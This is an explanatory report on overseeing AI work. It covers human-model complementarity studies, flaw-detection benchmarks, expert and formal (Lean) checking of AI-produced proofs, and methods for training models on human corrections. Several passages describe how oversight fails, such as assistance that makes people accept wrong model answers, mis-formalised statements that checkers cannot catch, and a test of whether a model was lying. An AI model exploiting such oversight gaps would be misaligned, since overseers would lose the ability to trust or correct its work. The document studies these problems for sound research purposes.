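This time people and the model did almost equally well, with people right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model right on 65.3%. But they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the items people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%. Choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini model in the same way would have scored at most 74.9%, because the two models made more of the same mistakes.

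Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of both kinds of help. Sonnet provided three possible answers in random order with short reasons. Gemini split tasks into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided tasks. Separating the items by whether the model's own answer was right shows what happened:

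| Share of items that people got right | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers, where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Three answers, where Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Divided tasks, where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Divided tasks, where Gemini was right | 78% | 89% |

Both kinds of help made people agree with the model more, whether or not it was right. On unsafe plans, for example, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the divided tasks. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a person who makes the same mistakes as the system can't correct them.

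By the break-even formula, replacing Sonnet's answers with those of people without help would improve accuracy only if more than 39% of Sonnet's answers were wrong. The three suggested answers raised that threshold to 44%. Sonnet was wrong 35% of the time, so people were less accurate than Sonnet with or without this help. With Gemini, the divided tasks lowered the threshold from 38% to 33%. Gemini was wrong 37% of the time, so people with this help were slightly more accurate than Gemini. This was because they spoiled fewer right answers than people without help, though they also fixed fewer wrong ones.

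Both interfaces seem to have discouraged people from thinking independently. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three answers was right, people seldom chose the right one. On a test of whether a model was lying, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer in such cases picked the right one, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

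The results varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a test about fairness, while the three answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. That loss may be due more to the particular assistant, which couldn't search the web, than to this kind of help. Shi and colleagues also caution that comparing the conditions does not establish what the help caused.

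People can avoid this influence if they answer without help and their answers are combined with the model's afterwards, but this requires a rule for deciding which answer to trust. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and form of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

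### Naming the right flaw

Most of these experiments counted right and wrong verdicts. But a person can correctly reject a draft for the wrong reason, and would then try to fix something that wasn't a flaw.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for testing whether models can find flaws in long solutions or arguments. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each contains both correct and flawed examples, with notes on the errors. A model has to decide whether each example is flawed and, if so, identify the error.

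On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as several stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the error. On difficult medical questions, the best model identified 80% of the errors, while a single clinician identified 34%. A group of clinicians had written the reference notes, so one clinician working alone may be a weak standard for comparison.

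The hardest arguments to critique were those that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of them, and human experts did so for 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another's descriptions, so some of these failures may be differences of opinion. Still, a correct conclusion seems to make people and models less likely to notice flaws in the argument for it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

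Outside such tests, models can already find many real errors for experts to check. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a GPT-5 checker that lists objective errors in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or figures that contradict the text, then reviews the list to remove false alarms. It found one paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million items when it was about 0.3 million.

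The researchers reviewed all 316 issues that the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. That is an average of about five reports per paper, one of them false. Most of the real errors were minor, but the researchers thought 86 of them could affect a paper's results or mislead readers. To measure how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of these, so an author who fixed every reported issue would still be left with many errors.

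### Which experiments measured repair

Bianchi and colleagues also had GPT-5 suggest corrections, and report that it proposed a correct one for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. It could decline when a fix would have required substantial rewriting. An expert using such a checker has to confirm that the error is real and that the correction is right.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models could improve their own summaries by revising them. Revision helped the larger models but did little for the small ones. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the researchers generated several critiques and used the most promising. Having the model write eight new summaries and keep the best worked about as well as revising with a well-chosen critique.

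In both cases, a model made the repairs. The experiments with code critiques, and with translation aids for people who knew only one of the languages, tested whether people noticed problems. In the two-option debates, repair took no extra skill, because rejecting the wrong answer left only the right one. Rejecting a flawed proof or program doesn't supply a correct one. None of these experiments gave a valid critique to people who could not have produced the draft and then measured how often they managed to repair it.

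## Experts checking mathematics that AI produced

During 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, and mathematicians then had to decide whether the proofs were right. A sandwiching experiment needs experts who already know the answers, but nobody knew the answers to these problems. The people checking the proofs were usually experts, so they were much better placed than an English speaker correcting a translation from Arabic, even though they had not managed to produce the proofs themselves.

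### The statement, the theorem and the announcement

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It is tempting to conclude that those papers must be correct, but that depends on what the code proves. Anyone checking such a result has to compare three things:

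- the *formal statement*, which is the theorem as someone has encoded it in Lean
- the theorem in the paper, written for people
- the achievement that the company announces.

One of the manuscripts claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but readers could easily assume so when a paper came with Lean code.

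A theorem can also differ from how it is described. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, described it as resolving one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. But Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that the proof is about a fluid pushed by an outside force, a version that mathematicians expected to be much easier and found less interesting. Mathematicians also disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code, but checking that code could not settle either dispute. In November, two mathematicians posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for a fluid without such a force.

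Sometimes AI-produced mathematics is correct, but the announcement overstates how new it is. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the answers were already online (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*). In August 2026, OpenAI published ten further results and said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, the mathematician Stephen Miller found that one proof depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, which OpenAI had cited only for a preliminary step. Another mathematician traced a second result to two earlier papers. OpenAI then changed the wording of its announcement.

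That repair took a few words and no mathematics. The person who wrote the original argument could find the flaw most easily, though a search might have been enough. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* describes a search that returned the 2016 paper as its first result, until OpenAI's own posting ranked above it.

### An audit of ten results

All ten of the August results came with Lean code, and researchers also reviewed them by hand. In *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined the result on quantum games. They then collected other people's reviews of all ten. By 27 August they had 18 assessments, with at least one for each result. In September they reported that no confirmed error remained in any of the principal results.

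This is encouraging, but the reviewers checked some proofs much more thoroughly than others, and the 18 assessments did not come from 18 independent reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project, wrote some of the material, and acknowledge that they are not independent of it. Nobody planted errors in the proofs, so there is no way to tell what share of errors these reviewers would have caught.

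One proof concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. A reviewer could not fully check the analytic steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki list the proof as the clearest priority for further scrutiny.

Later research provides a different kind of check. Other mathematicians have reused the method from one of the ten proofs, found independent support for the conclusion of another, and proved a stronger version of a third. A stronger theorem confirms a weaker one only if their assumptions match. Some of this follow-up work also used AI.

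The most instructive episode in the audit was a false alarm. The result on quantum games concerns two players who cooperate and share entangled particles. If they cannot win a game with certainty, the theorem says that their chance of winning many copies of it at once shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. One step of the proof builds up a list of copies that the players are assumed to have won. It follows this rule:

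> As long as the average chance of *losing* the remaining copies is above δ, add a copy whose chance of losing is above δ.

Here δ is a small number fixed in advance. The rule always works, because if the average is above δ, at least one copy must be above δ.

In the manuscript, the symbol for losing is the symbol for winning with a bar over it. The bar disappeared when software extracted the text from the PDF, so Sienicki and Sienicki read the first half of the rule as "as long as the average chance of *winning* is above δ", a condition that does not guarantee that any copy has a high chance of losing.

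They even had a counterexample, with two copies, a 95% chance that the players win each one, and a δ of 10%. The average chance of winning is above 10%, so the misread rule requires a copy with more than a 10% chance of losing, but both have only a 5% chance. Under the real rule, the list is already finished, because the average chance of losing is below 10%.

Sienicki and Sienicki published an objection whose counterexample was correct, but it refuted a rule that OpenAI's model had not written. They later went back to the typeset page, saw the bar, and withdrew the objection with an explanation. Anyone who had acted on the objection would have changed a correct line.

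Looking at the page settled this objection. The existing Lean code for the theorem could not have settled it, because a printed proof can contain a mistake even when its theorem is true. Someone who knew no quantum theory could have noticed that the extracted text lacked a bar, but would have had to follow the argument to see why it mattered.

### Flaws in the proofs

Other proofs did contain errors. Less than a day after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. According to Liu, OpenAI also revised fourteen others within days.

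Changing one character corrects a wrong sign in a proof. But if the rest of the argument works only with the wrong sign, the corrected proof no longer reaches its conclusion, and somebody has to find another way to reach it. The undergraduate who found the false start in a proof about multiples of 3 had the same problem.

Liu describes an AI referee called OSVerify, which his group helped to develop. One agent breaks a proof into parts and flags possible errors, and a second judges whether each error is substantial, minor or not real.

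The developers ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems in mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in each, although OpenAI had reviewed the preprints internally. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision, which suggests that the drafts were fairly close to correct proofs. Liu does not say how the eleven were chosen, so the results don't show how common mistakes are in the other manuscripts.

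Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems found nothing wrong with an early draft, but OSVerify then found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for the mathematician Q. Tang, and OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro tried to repair it, and three further AI reviews found no problems. OSVerify then found a second error that all three reviews had missed and that broke the proof again.

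A developer chose to report these successes, so tests on larger sets of proofs are a better guide to what OSVerify misses. The table below shows the share of incorrect solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. All methods used the same deliberately weak model.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify | Problems from current research |
|---|---|---|---|
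| One AI judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Sixteen judgements, combined by voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |

A zero means that the judge could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. OSVerify did much better, but it still accepted 42% of the incorrect solutions to research problems. Further training of the second agent reduced that to 38%. Stronger models would probably do better.

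A study of AI proofs of old theorems gives a clearer count of errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, without seeing the original proofs. An AI judge flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs as wrong. Two human experts reviewed all 29 and a sample of the rest, after which 26 errors remained. The judge found no errors in the proofs by two newer models.

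### Who repaired the proofs

The people in these cases did much less of the repairing than of the judging.

| Flaw | Who found it | Who repaired it | What a repair required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error affecting three manuscripts | OpenAI reported it | Nobody, since OpenAI withdrew them | A new argument |
| Mistakes in eleven preprints | OSVerify, and experts confirmed them | Liu does not say | Reworking steps but keeping the main conclusion |
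| First error in Tang's proof | OSVerify | GPT-6 Pro | Writing new steps |
| Error in the Manin proof | OSVerify | OSVerify suggested the fixes | Changes in three places |
| Errors in the Euclid proofs | An AI judge, and experts confirmed most of them | Claude Opus 4.6 | Proving the propositions again |

None of these is a clear case of someone repairing by hand a proof they could not have written. People can withdraw a paper or reject a proof without being able to write the proof themselves, but replacing a broken step usually takes some of the ability needed to write the whole proof. The models had that ability, so people could leave the repair to them.

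An overseer who works this way has to recognise a valid criticism and then confirm that the new version is right, which can be a lot of work. Claude Fable 5.1's proofs of Euclid's propositions averaged 702 words, compared with 314 in the standard English translation of Euclid. Li and colleagues also found that models tend to argue from definitions and basic assumptions, while Euclid more often cites theorems he has already proved. Some mathematicians complain that AI proofs dwell on trivial details and are hard to interpret.

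In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the wrong one, and checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. He would much rather have a system that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof and a formal statement he could read.

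### What Lean checks and what people check

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's AI, Claude. He made the proof public on 20 November 2026, at first as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

Nobody had to. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they had established:

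| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent programs checked it |

A person can run the last three checks with computing power and some knowledge of Lean, without being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis or even follow the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran many of the checks with an AI agent's help. The code had 175,187 files, and one independent checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

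Using several checkers guards against mistakes in Lean itself. Lean had recently had a *soundness bug*, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Other people wrote some of the additional checkers in different programming languages, so those checkers are unlikely to share such a fault. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

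A computer cannot answer the first question, because it cannot tell what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input and is closely connected to the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that wherever this function equals zero, the input is either a negative even number or has a real part of exactly ½. People have to check that the formal statement means the same thing. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, they need to read only about twenty lines to do this, including those for a more general version of the hypothesis.

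A statement of the Riemann hypothesis can be wrong in two ways. It could omit the exception for negative even numbers, which would make it false, because the zeta function equals zero at −2, −4 and so on. People would probably discover this mistake, since no one could prove the statement. The more dangerous mistake is to make the statement too easy to prove. If it covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1, of which there are none, a correct proof could be quite short, and every checker would accept it.

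Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was a good safeguard because experts had examined it independently of the new proof. The more general version, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, had less protection because Alpöge's release itself supplied the three lines that state it. In two of those lines, a "less than" sign excludes genuine zeros that would make the statement false if the sign were "less than or equal to". Artificial Wasteland tested the lines by removing one condition at a time and working out what the statement would then allow.

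People vetted the statement, and Lean checked the rest. Those people could not have produced the work they were overseeing, but they could vet the statement because stating the Riemann hypothesis is far easier than proving it, and mathematicians had been able to state it since 1859.

Lean also makes repairs safer. It reports where a step fails and rejects any replacement that doesn't work, so a model can try one repair after another without a person having to judge each attempt. But Lean checks each repair only against the formal statement, so it offers no protection if that statement is wrong.

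### Wrongly formalised statements

Kontorovich's paper reprints an imagined conversation, written by the mathematician Tim Gowers around 2000, that shows how easily this can happen. A mathematician asks a computer whether every sufficiently large set of a certain kind contains three evenly spaced numbers: a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer says yes, because any number in the set works if d is zero. The mathematician had meant three different numbers but had not said so.

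Experts make similar mistakes in real formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers from this top mathematics journal in Lean by hand. The team included people with experience of Lean and expertise in a range of fields. They reviewed every statement in depth for missing conditions and inconsistencies with the paper, then had AI models audit the statements three times.

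The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements after the experts had finished reviewing them. For 7 other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound on a positive quantity, and the bound includes the logarithm of a certain number. If that number is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the bound is zero, which is impossible for a positive quantity. The authors had assumed, without stating it, that the number was at least 2.

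Browning and colleagues reviewed the models' findings and fixed every mistake before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since. They had written the statements themselves, so they could make the repairs, but they had been unable to notice these particular mistakes unaided. The study gives no detection rate because it doesn't report how many mistakes the experts had already caught in their own review.

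In their instructions, the researchers invited the models to look for a simple proof or disproof of each theorem. This is useful for anyone who has to check a formal statement. If the formal statement of a major paper's main result has a very short proof, the statement is probably too easy.

Mistakes are also common in a larger public collection. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 fixes for wrongly formalised statements by October 2026. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but the share of statements that were wrong may differ, because a fix can cover several statements and a statement can need several fixes.

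Such mistakes can spread if other people build on them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are generally optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Work without a precise statement of success

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for this kind of oversight because about twenty lines could state what 17 million lines had to prove. Most work has no such short statement. A precise description of what Rebecca Green's medical letter should have said would be about as long as the letter, and writing it would require a urologist.

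Browning and colleagues found that some mathematicians rely on conventions that experts in their field know but their papers never state. For example, two papers may use the name "Fourier transform" for different things, and readers can't always tell from the text which one the author means. A reader can write to the author and ask, as Browning and colleagues did, but a patient or client who is asked what they want may not have decided in enough detail to answer.

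A valid argument is also not enough in the sciences. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a result in physics depends on modelling assumptions and approximations, and one in biology depends heavily on how well it fits the evidence. A computer could check every step from a model of a disease to a recommended dose, and the dose could still be wrong because the model left out something important about the disease.

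Software falls in between. People can state precisely that a refund must reduce a customer's total, and prove that a program always does this. But the program may have other flaws that nobody thought to rule out, like the website that works but stores its passwords unsafely. The overseer has to think of each requirement, and in the experiment with silent defects, people failed most often at choosing what to check.

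Formal checking is also less necessary for some work. Kontorovich notes that a long poem can be moving despite one badly chosen word, whereas a single error can make a proof worthless. If each step of a 1,000-step argument independently has a 99% chance of being right, the argument has only about a 0.004% chance of containing no errors. An overseer can improve a poem by correcting half its weak lines, but correcting half the errors in a proof doesn't make it valid.

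## Training a model on corrections

An overseer's correction improves one draft, and a developer can also train the model on it so that later drafts need less repair. Saunders and colleagues doubted that corrections could teach a model to do what the overseer cannot, but much depends on how the developer uses them.

### Three ways to use a correction

In one example from *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), a model had to write a function that adds the three lowest positive numbers in a list. Its draft sorted the list and added the first three numbers. That works for the example in the task, where every number is positive, but for −5, 7, 10 and 20 it gives 12 instead of 37. The corrected version has one extra line, which drops negative numbers and zero before sorting.

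A developer could use this in three ways:

- *Imitation:* train the model to write the corrected program when it gets this task.
- *Preference:* train the model to favour the corrected program over the draft.
- *Revision:* have a person write only a critique, let a model revise the draft, and train on the revision.

Imitation trains the model to write the corrected version y′ when given the task x. It minimises −log π(y′|x), where π(y′|x) is the probability that the model writes y′ given x. The draft does not appear in this loss, so the model learns from the correction exactly as it would from a demonstration. The model also learns to write any flaws the overseer left in.

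As Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), people may improve a draft only partly, and the result can still be far from the best answer. Preference training needs only the weaker assumption that the corrected version is better than the draft y. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] ).

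Here π₀ is the model before this training, β is a number that the developer chooses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The formula is the same as in the backflip experiment, except that a version now scores highly if the model has become more likely to write it. Before training, the two scores are equal, so the predicted chance that the overseer prefers the correction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and the model becomes twice as likely to write the correction and half as likely to write the draft, the predicted chance rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

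The two programs are identical up to the extra line, so everything before it cancels out of the formula. Training therefore concentrates on the point where the draft went wrong, which is an advantage over comparing two unrelated programs. *CAPO* (2025) applied the same idea to translation, treating human-edited translations as preferred and the raw machine drafts as rejected.

Revision requires the least work from the person. In the example, she only had to say that the program should "disregard negatives and 0", and a model could write the missing line. But a person or a test then has to confirm that the revision is right.

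### Early experiments with written critiques

In 2023, overlapping teams tested revision on summaries and on code. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired people to name the most important shortcoming in each of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. A model wrote five revisions in response to each critique, and a model picked the one that seemed to follow the critique best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. The same people also wrote their own summaries, which let the researchers compare the revisions directly with demonstrations.

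| Where the summaries came from | Preferred to a human-written summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 31.3% |

Training on revisions beat training on human summaries by a margin small enough to be chance. Even a tie is surprising, since the human summaries were generally better than the revisions. The researchers then had the last model write 64 summaries of each post and used a grader trained on comparisons to choose one. Judges preferred the chosen summary to a human summary 50.8% of the time, so critiques and comparisons seem to have taught the models different things.

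The revisions often failed to do what the critique asked. In a separate check, the chosen revisions dealt with the most important point in 57% of cases, compared with 31% when the model revised without seeing a critique. Without special training, smaller models were much worse at following such feedback. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the largest version got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8%. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier report on the same project, also found that only the largest models succeeded at this task more than occasionally.

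Chen and colleagues could check code more strictly, by running each revision through a set of tests. They started with simple Python tasks that a small model had failed in all 30 attempts. People explained what was wrong with one failed program per task, and another copy of the model, trained on 44 examples of human repairs, revised it. At least one revision passed the tests for 78 of the tasks (61%), so even a small model could learn to use critiques. The researchers then trained the original model on one passing revision for each of these 78 tasks and tested it on 100 new tasks.

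| Training data | New programs that passed on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Standard solutions that came with the tasks | 22% |
| Drafts that people had repaired | 33% |
| Drafts that a model revised using people's critiques | 36% |
| Drafts that a model revised using its own critiques | 19% to 25% |

The gap between 22% and 33% is the most important result for comparing correction with demonstration. Both sets of programs were correct and solved the same tasks, but the model learned more from the repaired drafts. Chen and colleagues suspect that the standard solutions were too different from what the model would have written, while the repairs kept most of the model's own program and changed the part that failed. Correction can therefore teach a model better than demonstration, even when the person could easily have given a demonstration.

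The people who wrote the critiques evidently could program. They also wrote repairs, spending an average of 27 minutes on each program, and could choose a draft that looked easy to correct. They did not have to notice that a draft was wrong, because every draft had already failed the tests. The experiment shows that a model can learn from critiques, but not that people who cannot program can write useful ones.

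Developers have since found other uses for critiques. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes graders that turn a written critique into rewards for individual words or passages, so that training can penalise only the flawed part of a draft. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from training a grader to make the same main points as a person's critique than from rewarding it only for its verdicts.

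The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even wrong ones. For an overseer who often raises false alarms, a model that objects to bad critiques would be more useful than one that always complies.

### Learning from edits to real drafts

People who use AI writing and coding assistants correct drafts anyway, because they need the result. Misra and colleagues studied how a model could learn from these edits. In their experiments, a language model played the user and had a list of hidden preferences for each kind of text, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. The simulated user was either a *thorough* editor, who changed each draft to satisfy the whole list, or a *partial* editor, who applied a random selection from it.

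After training on thousands of edits, each model wrote 200 new texts. The table shows the number of word changes a thorough editor then made per 100 words.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 94 | 51 | 49 |
| Imitation | 54 | 93 | 42 | 45 |
| Preference | 108 | 83 | 34 | 34 |
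| Both together | 21 | 36 | 34 | 49 |

Imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones. It achieved almost nothing with partial edits to summaries, as expected, because it treats an unfinished correction as the right answer. Preference training worked as well with partial edits to emails as with thorough ones, but it did badly on summaries, where combining the two methods helped enormously.

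The partial editor resembles an overseer who can improve a draft but not perfect it. However, the editor skipped a different selection of preferences each time, so its thousands of edits together exposed the model to all of them, whereas an overseer who can't recognise a certain kind of flaw will skip it every time.

Corrections to an older model's output can also hold back a better model. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations that an older system had produced and people had corrected. The corrected versions were closer to the old system's translation than to a newer model's in 55% of cases, and closer to the newer model's in about 24%. The editors had sensibly fixed what was wrong and kept the rest, but a developer who treats their versions as the standard will penalise the newer model for good translations that are worded differently. For instance, the style guide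 called for the English word "enter" in Hindi letters, while the edited texts used a formal Hindi word.

Edits by people are also scarce. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a translation model that learned to repair drafts by training on a stronger language model's edits. The developers kept an edit only if it improved an automatic score. Chat logs contain plenty of human feedback, but much of it is vague. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on users' comments on earlier answers, such as requests for clarification. This helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

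### Corrections that are only slightly better

In *coactive learning*, the model presents a draft, the user returns something slightly better, and the model adjusts before its next attempt. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proved in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* that, under certain conditions, a user whose corrections always fall short of the best answer does not limit what the model can learn.

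Suppose a system writes leaflets about medicines. The overseer values each useful fact in a leaflet at 2 points and each unexplained technical term at −1 point. The system can count facts and terms, but it has to learn these values.

| Leaflet | Useful facts | Unexplained terms | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Her correction | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| The best possible leaflet | 5 | 0 | 10 |

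The overseer has taken this medicine and knows that it makes people drowsy, so she adds that fact. She also replaces one term that she understands. She could not have written the best leaflet, because she doesn't know the other two facts.

The system describes each leaflet by a list of numbers φ, here the number of facts and the number of terms. It scores a leaflet by multiplying these by its current weights w and adding the results. After each correction, it updates the weights by the rule

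new w = old w + φ(correction) − φ(draft).

The system starts with weights of (0, 0), so all the leaflets tie and it happens to show the draft. Her correction changes the weights by (3, 2) − (2, 3) = (1, −1). The draft now scores 2 − 3 = −1, her correction scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the best leaflet scores 5. If the system can choose from all three next time, it will choose the best one, even though she never showed it that leaflet.

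This responds to the doubt about edits, at least in principle. Her correction was an answer, but it also showed a direction in which the system could go further than she could. To do so, the system already had to be able to write the better leaflet, and a leaflet's quality had to be a weighted sum of things the system could count.

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the usefulness of a correction by a number α between 0 and 1. If U is the value of a leaflet to the user, they require that

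U(correction) − U(draft) ≥ α × [U(best) − U(draft)].

Each correction must achieve at least a fraction α of the possible improvement. The leaflet gained 3 of a possible 9 points, so this correction satisfies the condition for any α up to 1/3. The system does not need the value of α.

Its *regret* in each round is the difference in value between the best possible leaflet and the one it showed. If every correction meets the condition, the average regret over T rounds is at most

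2R‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where w* stands for the user's true weights, ‖w*‖ is their length as a vector, and R is an upper limit on the length of φ.

The proof first limits the length of the learned weights. The system always shows the draft that it scores highest, so the correction never scores higher than the draft under the current weights. This keeps the length of the weights to at most 2R√T after T rounds. Each correction also increases the dot product of the learned weights and the true ones by exactly the value that the user added. The dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the user can have added at most 2R√T × ‖w*‖ in total. In each round, the user added at least a share α of the regret, so the total regret is at most 2R√T × ‖w*‖ / α. Dividing by T gives the bound.

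The bound falls towards zero for any fixed α, however small, so the system approaches the best possible work even with a less skilled overseer. It learns more slowly from such an overseer, and needs 100 times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee with an α of 1/10 as with an α of 1. No method can guarantee a faster decline than 1/√T in general, even if every correction is perfect.

Small improvements are easy to collect in some settings. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who had searched Google for answers to ten questions. They made a "corrected" ranking by moving the results a student clicked to the top. This ranking was better than Google's for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to separate human ratings of the results. Clicks were still informative when the experimenters had shown students the top ten results in reverse order.

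*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to problems where even an expert can make only small, local improvements. The paper proved limits on the expert's average effort, and the simple update rule worked well in its tests.

All of this requires α to stay above zero, which hidden flaws can prevent. Suppose some leaflets also state the wrong dose, and the overseer never notices. Her corrections then leave the dose as it was in the draft, so the system never learns to prefer the right one. Once the dose is the only flaw left, she returns the leaflet unchanged, achieving none of the possible improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims add a term to the bound for corrections that fall short, but that term does not shrink if she misses the same flaw in every round.

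### When the expert must know the right action

Robots learn from corrections too, and *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) fits coactive learning into a general method for teaching them. The best-known method of this kind, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), requires much more of the person. It comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010).

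One method of training on corrections was designed to solve a problem with learning from demonstrations. Suppose a system learns to steer a car in a racing game by copying an expert who stays in the middle of the road. When the system makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it reaches a position the expert never showed it, so it is likely to make another mistake. If the system errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

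DAgger lets the system drive and has the expert supply the right action for each position the system reaches. The developer adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the system on all of them and repeats the process. The extra cost is then at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε now measures errors in the situations the system itself encounters, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

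With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra loss over a drive of 100 steps is at most 10 under plain imitation. If u is 2, DAgger's bound is 0.2 plus the constant. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the 10 to 40 and doubles the 0.2 to 0.4.

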